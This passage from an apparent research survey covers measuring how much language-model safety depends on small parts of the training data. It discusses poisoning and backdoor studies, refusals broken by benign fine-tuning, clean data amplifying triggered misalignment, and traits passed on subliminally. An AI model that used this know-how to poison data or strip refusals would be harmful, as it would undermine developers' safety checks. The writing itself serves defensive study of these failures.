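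If the retrained model falls below 95%, removing six examples is enough to change the verdict, although a smaller set might also work. If it stays above 95%, the developer learns only that removing this particular set is not enough.

In one of Broderick and colleagues' examples, a trial of small loans to about 16,500 Mexican households, the loans appeared to lower business profits by $4.55 every two weeks, though the difference was not statistically significant. Based on one household's estimated influence, removing it would raise the result by $4.95. Removing it did change the loss to a gain of about $0.40, as predicted. Removing 15 households produced a statistically significant gain of $7.03.

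Broderick and colleagues trace such fragility to a low ratio of signal to noise. The signal, Δ, is the distance to the threshold. The noise, σ, is the number of data points times the root-mean-square effect of removing one. Their method can find a set containing a share α of the data that reverses the conclusion only if

Δ/σ ≤ √(α(1 − α)).

In the refusal example, Δ is 2 points and α is 0.001 (six examples out of 6,000). For the effects of six examples to add up to 2 points, the noise must be at least 63 points, which means a root-mean-square effect of at least 0.01 points per example.

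The standard error of an estimate shrinks as a dataset grows, but the effect of dropping the most influential 0.1% of the data generally does not, so a precise estimate can still be fragile. Some of the economics results, however, survived the removal of 5% or even 10% of the data.

The method is also hard to apply to a language model because it needs the size of each example's effect, whereas most influence estimates for large networks are reliable only for ranking examples. A developer with only a ranking could use the dose-response test to narrow down how many examples have to be removed before the verdict changes.

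The verdict can also change with the random seed used in training. If refusal rates vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, about one training run in six will have a rate below 95% even with the full dataset. The verdict should therefore apply to the average rate over seeds. Showing that an average of 94.9% is below 95% would take about 3,100 runs, but an average of 94% would need only about 32, so it makes sense to remove a few more examples than the estimate requires and report the larger count.

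### Counts that are too low or too high

The count of six is based on the assumption that the effects add up. Suppose the model needs two of the six examples together to recognize a certain kind of request. Removing either one lowers the refusal rate by 0.4 points, but removing the other as well lowers it no further. Removing all six then lowers the rate by only 1.7 points, to 95.3%, so the estimated count was too low for this set.

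The count can also be too high because of what statisticians call masking. The two duplicate refusals in the earlier example would both be near the bottom of the sorted list, because neither matters alone. The developer would report a count of six when removing those two would be enough.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, prove that adding up individual effects can select the wrong set even in linear regression. One cause is leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that describes how strongly a data point pulls the fitted line toward itself. If a point has leverage *h*, its influence estimate is only 1 − h times the true effect of removing it. If the dataset contains *c* copies of the point, removing all of them has

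c(1 − h) / (1 − ch)

times the effect of removing one. For two copies with a leverage of 0.4, that is six times the effect. The two influence estimates add up to only 1.2 times the effect of a single removal, so they understate the joint effect by a factor of five.

Hu and colleagues call this amplification. They also describe cancellation, in which removing two points changes the result less than removing just one of them, even though removing either one alone shifts the result in the same direction.

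One remedy is to remove the most influential example, refit the model, recalculate the scores and repeat. Hu and colleagues found that this greedy method chose sets with more influence than those taken from a single sorted list in linear regression, logistic regression and a small neural network that classifies handwritten digits. For the neural network, they averaged over five training runs. At that rate, building a set of six examples would take 30 retraining runs, plus new influence scores after each removal.

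The greedy method can still fail because it never puts back an example it has removed. If the most influential pair doesn't include the most influential single example, the method will miss that pair. Yet it was the only method that passed every test in Huang, Burt and colleagues' *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024). It could pass despite this weakness because the tests required only finding some small set whose removal reversed the sign of a regression coefficient, and several sets may do that.

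Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, measured how far the greedy method falls short by solving a simple case exactly. For a regression with one coefficient, removing a set of points lowers the coefficient by

(sum of xᵢrᵢ over the removed points) / (sum of xᵢ² over the remaining points),

where *xᵢ* is the input and *rᵢ* is the amount by which the outcome exceeds the fitted value. In the earlier example, the mean of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 is 4, and every *xᵢ* is 1. Removing the 10 lowers the mean by 6/4, or 1.5, and removing both 4 and 10 lowers it by 6/3, or 2. A set can therefore be influential because its members pull hard on the result or because little data remains to hold the result in place.

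To find the best set of size *k*, the algorithm starts with a guess *g* for the ratio and picks the *k* points with the largest values of xᵢrᵢ + gxᵢ². It then uses that set's ratio as the next guess and repeats until the set stops changing. Choosing 100,000 points out of a million took less than 0.2 seconds.

The greedy method usually came close to the largest possible effect but often chose different points from the exact search. In a trial of small loans in Mongolia, the two methods diverged at one set size, and the greedy method continued to find a smaller effect than the exact search as the sets grew. A greedy search may therefore give a developer a reasonable idea of how many examples a verdict depends on, but it is weaker evidence about which ones. Konrad and Kuschnig's exact solution does not extend to neural networks, which have no comparable formula.

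Estimating the interactions between examples requires less retraining. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* adds a term for each pair of examples, based on how similarly they shift the measurement. In six tests on models up to ResNet-9, an image classifier, the new estimates ranked the effects of removing groups much more accurately than plain sums did. But the extra term comes from the curvature of the measurement, not from the change in the training loss when examples are removed. In Hu and colleagues' regression examples, the measurement is a linear function of the parameters, so the term would be zero and the estimates would miss the amplification.

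### A ranking that depends on two votes

The clearest demonstration on AI data comes from rankings of language models. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users send a prompt to two models and vote for the better answer. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the fewest votes whose removal would change which model ranked first.

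Chatbot Arena converts votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also use to rank sports teams. Each language model *i* has a score θᵢ, and the probability that it beats model *j* is

1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − θⱼ))).

Two models with equal scores each have an even chance of winning, and a model whose score is 1 higher has a 73% chance. The fitting software finds the scores that make the observed votes most probable. It counts a tie as one win and one loss, and counts every other vote twice so that all votes have equal weight.

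To test the top position, Huang and colleagues start with the model whose score is closest to the leader's. They estimate each vote's influence on the gap between the two scores, remove the votes that most support the gap, and refit all the scores. If the order does not change, they try the next closest model. They report a change only when refitting confirms it.

Removing just two votes (0.003%) from a historical set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes moved first place from one version of GPT-4 to another. In both votes, the new leader had lost to a much weaker model, once on a question about Python packages and once on a request for C++ project ideas. Huang and colleagues used GPT-5.1 as a judge, and it preferred the GPT-4 answer both times, so the two votes may have been unusual or careless.

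The other datasets ranged widely:

| Dataset | Judge | Votes or games removed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | None | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
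| MT-bench | Language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| ATP tennis | None | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

MT-bench was far more robust than the other language-model rankings. Replacing GPT-4 with Claude-v1 at the top required removing 92 human votes. Huang and colleagues suggest that its 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges explain this. MT-bench also compares only six models, so its top models may be further apart.

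Chatbot Arena's top ranking is fragile partly because the gap between the leading models is small. When Huang and colleagues excluded every vote involving the second-placed model, changing the leader took 38 removals. Excluding the models in second to fifth place raised this to 63, still only about 0.1% of the votes. A low count can mean that the result was nearly a tie, so it is hard to interpret without knowing how far the result was from the threshold. In the refusal example, raising the threshold from 95% to 96% lowers the estimated count from six to three.

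The rankings looked much more stable when votes were removed at random. Deleting a random 1% of the human votes, about 575, left the leader of Chatbot Arena unchanged in 77 of 100 trials. In every other dataset, the leader stayed first in all 100 trials. Chatbot Arena also publishes a ranking that treats models with overlapping confidence intervals as tied, but removing 29 specific votes still changed which models shared first place.

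Masking can cause the method to miss fragility, so a search that finds nothing does not prove that a ranking is robust. But Huang and colleagues refitted the scores without each set they report, which confirmed that removing it changes the ranking.

### From a ranking to a reward model

That certainty depends on the Bradley-Terry model's simplicity. It has one parameter per language model, and its loss is convex, so every fit to the same votes gives the same scores. Refitting takes so little computation that checking both first place and the top five on about 50,000 votes took less than three minutes on a laptop.

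Developers also use the Bradley-Terry formula to train reward models for RLHF, but in these models a neural network calculates the score from the text of each answer. The loss is no longer convex in the network's parameters, and two training runs on the same comparisons can give different scores. Retraining a reward model once without a set of comparisons therefore cannot confirm that removing them changes a verdict.

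A comparison can also have much wider effects in a neural reward model than on Chatbot Arena. An Arena vote directly concerns two models, and every decisive vote that Huang and colleagues examined involved at least one of the two models that changed places in the ranking. In a reward model, a comparison between two answers about locks might change the scores of answers about computer security. The developer must then train the language model on the new rewards before measuring refusals, and that training adds another source of randomness.

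A developer can still use the search to find comparisons worth checking. Testing them would require retraining both the reward model and the language model with several seeds, and would give a statistical estimate instead of a definite answer.

### How many added documents change a model

Counting removals does not measure how many poisoned examples an attacker would have to add to change a model. Earlier research on poisoned pretraining data assumed that an attacker controls a certain percentage of the dataset. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether an attack's success depends on that percentage.

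Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on datasets that grew with model size, from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The number of poisoned documents needed was nearly the same at every size, so the share of poisoned data needed fell by a factor of about 43 from the smallest dataset to the largest. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they poisoned the fine-tuning data.

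A larger dataset therefore gives less protection than a percentage suggests. If an attack needed a fixed share of the data to succeed, the attacker would need 43 times as many documents for the largest dataset. Differential privacy's group guarantee also depends on how many examples change, not on their share of the data. In Broderick and colleagues' regressions, by contrast, the share that must be removed to reverse a conclusion stays roughly constant as similar data accumulates, so the number of examples grows. Developers should report both the number and the share, and not assume that removals and additions scale the same way.

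The study is limited to backdoors, which are narrow behaviors that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. Ordinary documents rarely contain the trigger, so adding more of them may do little to counteract the poison. Poison meant to make a model stop refusing in general would have to outweigh all the refusals in the training data, so the number of poisoned documents required might grow with the dataset. The largest model tested was also much smaller than today's largest models.

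### Restoring refusals with one example

In January 2026, researchers reported that a single added example can also have a large protective effect. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, first damaged aligned models by fine-tuning them on 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs. They then fine-tuned each model again on one example, a short refusal to explain how to bypass security checks. The attack success rates were:

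| Model | Original | After harmful fine-tuning | After one refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

The repair worked about as well after 1,000 harmful examples. It also suppressed backdoors planted during fine-tuning. With the trigger present, Llama's attack success rate fell from 92.7% to zero. OpenAI's fine-tuning service requires at least ten examples, so the GPT-4.1 experiments used ten, and the model's attack success rate fell from 96.4% to zero.

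An algorithm selected the refusal from 256 candidates, and each model trained on it for ten passes. On a damaged Llama 2 model with an attack success rate of 95.2%, three general refusals lowered the rate to between 0% and 0.3%, but a refusal to write malware left it at 16.4% and a refusal to give personal financial advice left it at 15.2%.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the repair to the direction of the gradients. They found that the gradient of one general refusal lies mostly in a few directions, which largely overlap with the main directions of the average gradient over the whole candidate set (0.75 to 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1). They also report that these directions are nearly opposite to those of the harmful examples. One refusal can therefore push the model in much the same direction as hundreds would.

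The overlap is better evidence for this explanation than the small number of directions is. A text's gradient for a weight matrix is a sum of one rank-one term per token, so a short text can involve only a limited number of directions, whatever its subject.

The repaired models may also refuse too much. All three ended with lower attack success rates than they had before the harmful fine-tuning. Their scores on database queries, math and summarization barely changed, but these tasks do not test whether the models now refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

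For Llama 3.1, one example changed the attack success rate by 95.5 points, while Paulo and colleagues' filtering experiment implied an average effect of about 0.004 points per example. The effects differ largely because the repair trained the model on a single refusal, repeated ten times, whereas in a fine-tuning set of 6,000 examples that refusal would supply one gradient in 6,000.

Removing this refusal from the original models' training data would have changed almost nothing, because those models had probably learned from many refusals that pushed in the same direction. The repair is therefore also not a leave-one-out effect. These refusals are similar enough that one can substitute for hundreds, which also makes each one nearly redundant in the original dataset.

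## Safety loss that no single example explains

Attribution methods divide a change in behavior among training examples. This works well if each example has a roughly fixed effect, but an example's effect can depend on how far training has gone and what else is in the dataset.

One early explanation of fragility relied on the size of datasets rather than on individual examples. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) treated a language model as a program for compressing text, and compared its datasets to springs joined end to end. In their theory, new data changes how well the model compresses each earlier dataset, by an amount inversely proportional to that dataset's size. Pretraining data is far larger than alignment data, so new data mostly affects alignment, and the model tends to return to its pretraining behavior, which Ji and colleagues call elasticity.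 Their theorem describes an idealized model trained on all the data together, whereas developers align and fine-tune in sequence. Dataset size also cannot explain why 100 selected harmless-looking examples did far more damage than 100 random ones in He and colleagues' experiment.

### Curvature that bends training toward unsafe directions

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) offer a geometric explanation in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*. They treat alignment as a set of skills, such as refusing harmful requests. A model's score on a skill is the average log-probability it gives to ideal answers, and the safety loss is the drop in that score after fine-tuning. If the starting model is optimal for the skill, changing its parameters by a small displacement *d* causes a safety loss of about ½*d*ᵀ*Fd*, where *F* is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly the model's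 answers respond to parameter changes in each direction.

The theory applies when three conditions hold:

- Sensitivity is low-rank. A few directions contain nearly all the curvature in *F*, so only movement along them does much damage.
- The first updates are nearly orthogonal to those directions. At the start, the fine-tuning gradient has almost no component along them.
- Curvature couples the task to safety. As the parameters move, the fine-tuning gradient turns toward the sensitive directions, and γ is a lower limit on the strength of this effect.

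Let *g* be the fine-tuning gradient at the start, *K* the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss, and *t* the training time, roughly the number of steps times the learning rate. The displacement is then

d(t) = −tg + (t²/2)Kg + terms of order t³.

The second condition means that the first term contributes almost nothing to movement in the sensitive directions. The third means that the second term contributes at least γt²/2, measured in units that account for *F*. The safety loss is half the square of this movement, so it is at least γ²t⁴/8, and doubling the training time multiplies this lower bound by 16.

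Suppose a model has one parameter *a* for the new task and one parameter *b* that affects refusals. The fine-tuning loss is −a − 0.2ab, the safety loss is 50b², and both parameters start at 0. At first, only *a* changes. As *a* grows, raising *b* also starts to lower the fine-tuning loss, so *b* begins to rise. After time *t*, *a* is about *t* and *b* is about 0.1t², so the safety loss is about 0.5t⁴, which is 0.03 at t = 0.5, 0.5 at t = 1 and 8 at t = 2.

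An influence score computed on the starting model would be zero here for two separate reasons. The safety loss is at its minimum, so its gradient is zero, and the fine-tuning gradient has no component along *b*.

Measuring each example's effect at the end of training solves only part of the problem. Suppose 100 identical examples each supply a hundredth of the fine-tuning loss, and training lasts until t = 1. With *k* of the examples, the safety loss is 0.5(k/100)⁴. One example alone causes a loss of 0.000000005, but removing one from the full set lowers the loss by about 0.02. The derivative of the whole run, computed with all 100 examples present, correctly predicts this reduction. But summing it over the 100 examples gives 2, four times the actual total loss of 0.5.

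### How well the evidence supports the theory

The assumption that the starting model is optimal for every safety skill is doubtful. The single-refusal repair described earlier left three models with lower attack success rates than before the damage, so the original models had room to improve. If the safety score has any slope at the start, fine-tuning can raise or lower it in proportion to *t*, and early on this change is larger than one proportional to t⁴. Springer and colleagues propose a weaker assumption in an appendix, but it still requires the slope to be zero.

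The proof also has a gap. The formula ½dᵀFd has an error of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ when *t* is small, so the proof does not guarantee the predicted loss in the early phase it is meant to describe.

In their experiments, Springer and colleagues first estimated *F* from 100 safe answers and found that its curvature was concentrated in a few directions, as the theory requires. They then fine-tuned two models on seven datasets, and a judge scored the harmfulness of the answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 to 5. They did this with full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, and with LoRA, which freezes them and trains small added matrices. Some of the scores were:

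| Fine-tuning data | Llama 3.2 3B, full | Llama 3.2 3B, LoRA | Qwen3 1.7B, full | Qwen3 1.7B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| 100 math problems | 1.38 | 1.10 | 3.42 | 3.63 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 1.76 | 1.31 | 2.92 | 2.68 |
| 100 selected Alpaca examples | 3.70 | 1.18 | 3.68 | 3.15 |
| 100 explicitly harmful examples | 4.51 | 4.89 | 3.98 | 4.55 |

An overlap score for each fine-tuned model measures how far its weights moved in the sensitive directions. With full fine-tuning, the score separated the damaging datasets from the benign ones, except for the selected Alpaca examples. With LoRA, the score showed no clear relationship to harmfulness.

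These results support the idea that some directions matter more for safety than others. They don't test the fourth-power law, because Springer and colleagues did not measure γ or track how the safety loss grew during training. The overlap score uses the final weights, so it can't show whether curvature bent the path or the first updates were already harmful. The claim that benign fine-tuning inevitably damages safety is too strong, since Llama's score did not rise after LoRA training on math problems.

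### Benign data without conflicting outliers

A more direct challenge to example-level explanations came in September 2026. According to the gradient-conflict explanation, harmless data breaks safety because a few outliers have gradients that oppose the safety training. *When Safety Routing Breaks* tested this by choosing the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict, using two published ranking methods. The experiment used three versions of Llama 3.1 8B: the original, and two with extra safety training on 256 or about 10,000 examples. The attack success rates, averaged over two seeds, were:

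| Version | Least conflict, He and colleagues' method | Least conflict, second method | Random 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.7% | 66.7% | 76.2% |
| 256 safety examples | 54.2% | 61.8% | 83.0% |
| 10,000 safety examples | 54.6% | 70.6% | 63.4% |

Before fine-tuning, the rates were 6.2% for the original and 0% for the other two. Avoiding conflict usually reduced the damage, but every set of 100 still broke most of the refusals. Conflicting outliers are therefore enough to break safety, but they aren't necessary.

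The study's explanation is that alignment teaches a model to connect its internal recognition of a harmful request to a refusal, and that benign fine-tuning disrupts this connection near the output. In the last layer, one measure of safety-related curvature rose by a factor of 11.2 after fine-tuning, compared with 1.2 for a science-question task. The internal signal for refusing was still present, but the signal for complying was now stronger. Ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0%. In the version with the most safety training, starting each answer with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry" lowered the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% without changing the weights.

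The recovery results are good evidence that fine-tuning does not erase the model's knowledge about harmful requests. The evidence that the last layer causes the safety loss is weaker. It comes partly from copying the last layer's activations from the safe model into the damaged one, which restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing. But a model computes its output directly from those activations, so copying them would restore most of the preference no matter where in the network the damage occurred.

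The training recipe also matters. Full fine-tuning on 100 examples lowered the original Llama's MMLU score from 68.6% to 55.0%, so it damaged general capability as well as refusals. With LoRA, the attack success rate was only 2.4% after 100 examples but reached 44.8% after 5,000.

This helps reconcile the study with results that trace the harm to a subset of examples. In He and colleagues' experiment, random examples did limited damage, so selected examples could do much more. When random examples already bring the attack success rate to 76%, selection can make less difference. Springer and colleagues found the same pattern with full fine-tuning. In Llama, where random examples did little damage, the selected Alpaca examples raised harmfulness much more than random ones did. In Qwen, they raised it somewhat more. SafeTulu's gains over random removal also show that some examples matter more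 than others, but a low conflict score does not reliably show that an example is harmless.

### Clean data that strengthens bad data

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues reported in *Homeopathic Learning* (November 2026) that clean examples can make bad ones more harmful. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 970 answers that exploited the grading rules of small tasks, under a system prompt telling the model that its only goal was to pass the grading script. Under the same prompt, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training.

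They then replaced 80% of the examples with the untrained model's own answers to similar tasks, under an ordinary assistant prompt. The misalignment rate under the training prompt rose to 15.7%, even though only 194 bad examples remained. The rate was 4.5% under the ordinary prompt, so the clean data had strengthened a backdoor without making the model misaligned in general. Each figure averages the highest rates that three runs reached during training, so the final rates may have been lower.

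The effect was much larger in another experiment. A copy of Qwen3-8B instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. A student model trained on these lists never answered in German. When Clarke and colleagues added 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction, the student answered Michael in German 72% of the time and never answered anyone else in German. Training on the 5,000 lists alone for the same number of steps had no effect, so longer training does not explain the result.

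They explain this with a regression model. In the bad data, the task and the trigger (here, the name Michael) always appear together, so the student can't tell which one goes with the trait. It attributes the trait mostly to the task, because that requires a smaller change to the model. Clean examples of the same task without the trigger rule this out. With *p* bad examples and *m* clean ones, the share of the trait that the student shows when it sees the trigger is

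L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qm)),

where *q* measures how closely the clean tasks resemble the bad ones, from 0 to 1, and *a* and *c* are constants. With the illustrative values a = 50, c = 1,500 and q = 1, 5,000 bad examples give a share of 0.03 alone and 0.76 with 100,000 clean examples.

The effects of the two groups of number lists are far from additive. Each group has essentially no effect on its own, but together they produce a rate of 72%. Removing either group from the mixture would lower the rate by about 72 points, so the two effects add up to 144 points, although removing both groups can lower it by only 72. The duplicate refusals showed the opposite error, since their separate effects added up to less than their joint effect. An influence score therefore describes an example within a particular dataset, and a developer who tests a suspicious subset alone may wrongly conclude that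 it is harmless.

The type of clean data matters. In the misalignment experiment, the rate was 9.7% when the clean examples were general instructions from Alpaca. With math problems it was 6.0%, no higher than with bad data alone. The language experiments used only two small models. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from all the number-list examples, the effect disappeared, so the finding concerns backdoors and does not mean that clean data generally makes bad data worse.

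### Adding pairwise terms to influence scores

The pairwise terms from *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* are a partial repair. Let uᵢ = H⁻¹∇ℓ(zᵢ), which is proportional to the estimated parameter shift from removing example *i*, and let *B* be the Hessian of the measurement. The estimated effect of removing a group *K* is then

Δ(K) ≈ (1/n) × Σ ∇φᵀuᵢ + (1/(2n²)) × Σ uᵢᵀBuⱼ.

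The first sum is the ordinary estimate, and the second contains the pairwise terms.

This helps when the safety loss is at its minimum but the examples move the model in a direction to which that loss is sensitive. Suppose the safety loss is 50b² and, starting from *b* = 0, each of *k* examples moves *b* by a small amount *s*. Adding them all raises the loss by 50k²s². The ordinary estimate of this increase is zero, while the pairwise terms give the correct value.

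The repair does not cover the fourth-power law or the dilution effect. In the two-parameter example, the estimated shifts have no component along *b* at the start, so the pairwise terms are also zero. In the dilution experiments, clean examples change what the student learns from the bad ones, but the formula treats each example's shift as fixed. An earlier method by Samyadeep Basu, Xuchen You and Soheil Feizi corrects the shifts, but it gave unstable results in the new study's comparisons.

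The pairwise terms improved data selection. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* used them to choose 5% of about 270,000 examples for fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B. The model averaged 66.9 over seven tasks, none of which measured safety, compared with 63.0 with random selection and 57.3 with ordinary influence scores, which tended to favor redundant examples.

### Traits carried by data with no visible sign of them

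The German lists are a case of subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, describe the original experiment by Alex Cloud and colleagues. A teacher model told to love owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a student model trained on them came to prefer owls too. The effect occurs mainly when the teacher and student start as the same model. According to *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, Cloud's team also passed on misalignment by training a student on a misaligned model's written reasoning.

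Filtering by content can't catch such data. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) points out that even if tracing identified the right examples, their relation to the behavior would remain unclear.

Later work has explained part of the mechanism. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Simon Schrodi and colleagues found that the transfer depends on a few "divergence tokens", where teachers with different traits would predict different tokens. Blank and colleagues found that the teacher's instructions act much like a steering vector, a fixed direction added to the model's activations, and that the student learns a similar vector. Undoing the student's change along that direction removed more than half of the trait. The gradients contain a small but consistent component in this direction, which accumulates under the Adam optimizer, but under plain SGD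 a few very large gradients outweigh it.

Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, and Blank and colleagues observed it only with low-rank training. Clarke and colleagues found it with full fine-tuning as well, though it usually faded in later passes through the data.

Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) show in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* that a single gradient can be a very poor guide to what a model will learn. They gave a teacher a known steering vector and trained students on the same number sequences, one using the tokens the teacher had sampled and the other using the teacher's probabilities for every possible token. The students' initial gradients were almost identical, and both pointed in a direction quite unlike the teacher's vector. After many steps, the student trained on probabilities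 had recovered the vector almost exactly from a few hundred sequences, while the student trained on sampled tokens fell well short even with tens of thousands.

The first gradient multiplies each component of the vector by the curvature in that direction, so components in flat directions nearly vanish. A score based on the first gradient would therefore be nearly the same for the two kinds of training data, although they lead to very different models. Continued training restores the components in flat directions but also amplifies the random error from sampling tokens.

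Example-level scores can sometimes detect subliminal effects. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) selected 25,000 ordinary preference pairs from 740,000 with a method introduced in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*. Each pair's score is how much a prompt describing a trait, such as sycophancy, increases a model's preference for the chosen answer over the rejected one. Training on the selected pairs increased sycophancy or misalignment more than training on random pairs did, and the effect carried over to other models. The method can therefore find and rank many examples whose individual contributions are too small to notice. However, it requires a prompt describing the trait, so a developer has to know what to look for.

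## Building and testing a usable fragility metric

A usable fragility metric would give a developer an estimate of how much a specified behavior changes when a specified part of the training data changes, along with the uncertainty of that estimate. Each requirement in the table guards against a failure seen in earlier experiments or examples.

| Requirement | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|
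| Measure behavior, not only loss | A model stops refusing while its loss barely rises |
| Name the data change and the training stage | A developer treats tolerance of deletions as evidence of tolerance of later fine-tuning |
| Use calibrated units | Predictions ten times too large still pass a rank test |
| Give an interval that covers training randomness | A lucky seed looks like an effect of the data |
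| Include the tail | Severe failures on a few prompts, or in a few training runs, disappear into the average |
| Test groups and interactions | Two duplicate refusals each look unnecessary |
| Confirm by retraining | A ranking finds examples on the right subject that hardly affect the behavior |
| Allow comparison between models | One model looks more fragile only because it started closer to the threshold |
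| Keep the cost affordable | Results exist only for very small models |

Even when fragility scores share a unit, a report comparing models should include the starting rate of harmful answers. A rise from 1% to 3% and a rise from 40% to 42% are both 2 percentage points, but the first triples the rate. The report should also give the number and share of training examples changed, and evaluators should use the same prompts and judge for every model.

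### How the candidates compare

| Candidate | Question it answers | What it guarantees | Access needed | Requirements it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability bound | How far could any replacement move the loss? | A limit for every dataset, if the assumptions hold | The training procedure and limits on its gradients and curvature | Behavior, tail, calibrated units for large networks |
| Privacy guarantee | How much could a few changes alter the chance of any outcome? | A limit for every dataset and outcome | Control of the training run | Large groups, calibrated units, cost in capability |
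| Leave-k-out retraining | What happens without this group? | A statistical estimate for the groups tested | Data, recipe, starting checkpoint, computing power | Cost, if there are many groups |
| Influence score | Which examples seem to matter most? | Nothing about the effect of removal | The model and its training data | Calibrated units, interval, interactions, retraining |
| Exact metagradient | How would this run respond to small changes in weight? | An exact derivative for one run | Data, code, batch order and optimizer states | Interval (unless repeated), interactions, retraining |
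| Smallest flipping set | How few removals reverse a verdict? | An upper limit on that number, once retraining confirms it | As for retraining, plus estimated effect sizes | Comparison between models, tail, cost |

Leave-k-out retraining comes closest to meeting the requirements, but a developer can realistically test only a few groups, and testing random groups provides little information about the worst case. It is therefore sensible to choose the groups with influence scores or metagradients, then measure their effects by retraining without them.

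### Scores based on perturbing the weights

Another kind of score doesn't use the training data. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) change a model's weights at random and observe when it stops refusing. They draw a random direction, scale it in each layer to the length of that layer's weights, and move the weights along it by up to half that length in either direction. At each of about 20 points along this line, they count how many of 80 harmful requests the model answers, using keywords to recognize refusals.

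Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna all kept refusing when their weights were perturbed within a region around the original values, which Peng and colleagues call the safety basin, but their refusals dropped abruptly outside it. The VISAGE score is the average safety margin, defined as 100 minus the percentage attack success rate, over models perturbed in three random directions. Before any perturbation, the four models' attack success rates were all between 0.2% and 2.5%, but VISAGE separated them more clearly, with Llama 3 highest and Vicuna lowest.

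Computing the score takes about 4,800 short answers and no training, so it easily meets the compute requirement. But it measures sensitivity to random movement, whereas training data moves the weights in particular directions. In a model with 7 billion parameters, a random direction typically has only about 0.00001 of its length along any given direction, so the score barely tests the few sensitive directions that Springer and colleagues describe. Measuring how far fine-tuning moves the weights wouldn't solve this, because in Li, Zhao and colleagues' experiment benign and harmful fine-tuning moved Llama 2 equally far, but only the harmful data broke its refusals.

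As written, the VISAGE formula also averages only over perturbed models with an attack success rate below 100%, so a model that fails completely just outside a narrow basin could score as highly as one with a wide basin. Peng and colleagues report that models with higher scores stay safer after fine-tuning, but they studied only four models, which differ in many other ways.

Some defenses train a model to stay safe while its weights or internal activations are perturbed. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, tested two of them, Vaccine and Booster, by fine-tuning models on a sentiment task in which half of the data was harmful. Qwen 3.5 4B gave harmful answers to 69% of test prompts with Vaccine, 67% with Booster and 55% with no defense. On Llama 3.1 8B, both defenses did slightly better than no defense. A model's tolerance of perturbations during safety training is therefore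 weak evidence that it will stay safe after fine-tuning on new data.

### A protocol with illustrative numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer fine-tunes a pretrained model on 20,000 examples, including 2,000 refusals, and wants to know how much the model's safety depends on small parts of that set.

The developer first defines the measurement as the average rate of harmful answers to 500 harmful requests, with 20 answers sampled for each. The current rate is about 3% and the limit for release is 5%, so a rise of 2 points would be unacceptable. The developer uses a separate set of 500 requests to rank the training examples, because a ranking based on the test requests might succeed only by fitting their wording.

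The developer next measures the noise between seeds by training ten models on the full data. Their rates average 3.0%, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. By the earlier power formula, ten runs per arm can detect a difference of about 1.5 points. However, ten runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 2.2 points. If the true value is 2.2, ten runs per arm can detect only differences of about 2.7 points or more, so the developer should keep some of the budget for extra runs.

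The developer then ranks the training examples by their influence on the log-odds of refusing, averaged over the ranking requests and over five seeds. With exact metagradients, this takes as much computation as 15 to 25 training runs. The training recipe also has to be smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom cite a result that, without smoothness, no method that adds up scores for individual examples can predict the outcome well.

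The developer then retrains the model, using the same ten seeds in every arm. The randomly removed examples match the top-ranked ones in category and length, and the developer draws a new random group for each seed so that the result does not depend on one draw. Removing the bottom-ranked group checks the ranking, because it should do much less damage than removing the top-ranked group.

The last two arms test the effect of adding data. One mixes ten harmful answers into the original training set. The other fine-tunes each of the ten finished models on 100 harmless examples, as a customer might.

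| Change to the data | Harmful answers | Change from full data (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | |
| 10 top-ranked examples removed | 3.4% | 0.4 points (−0.7 to 1.5) |
| 30 top-ranked examples removed | 4.4% | 1.4 points (0.3 to 2.5) |
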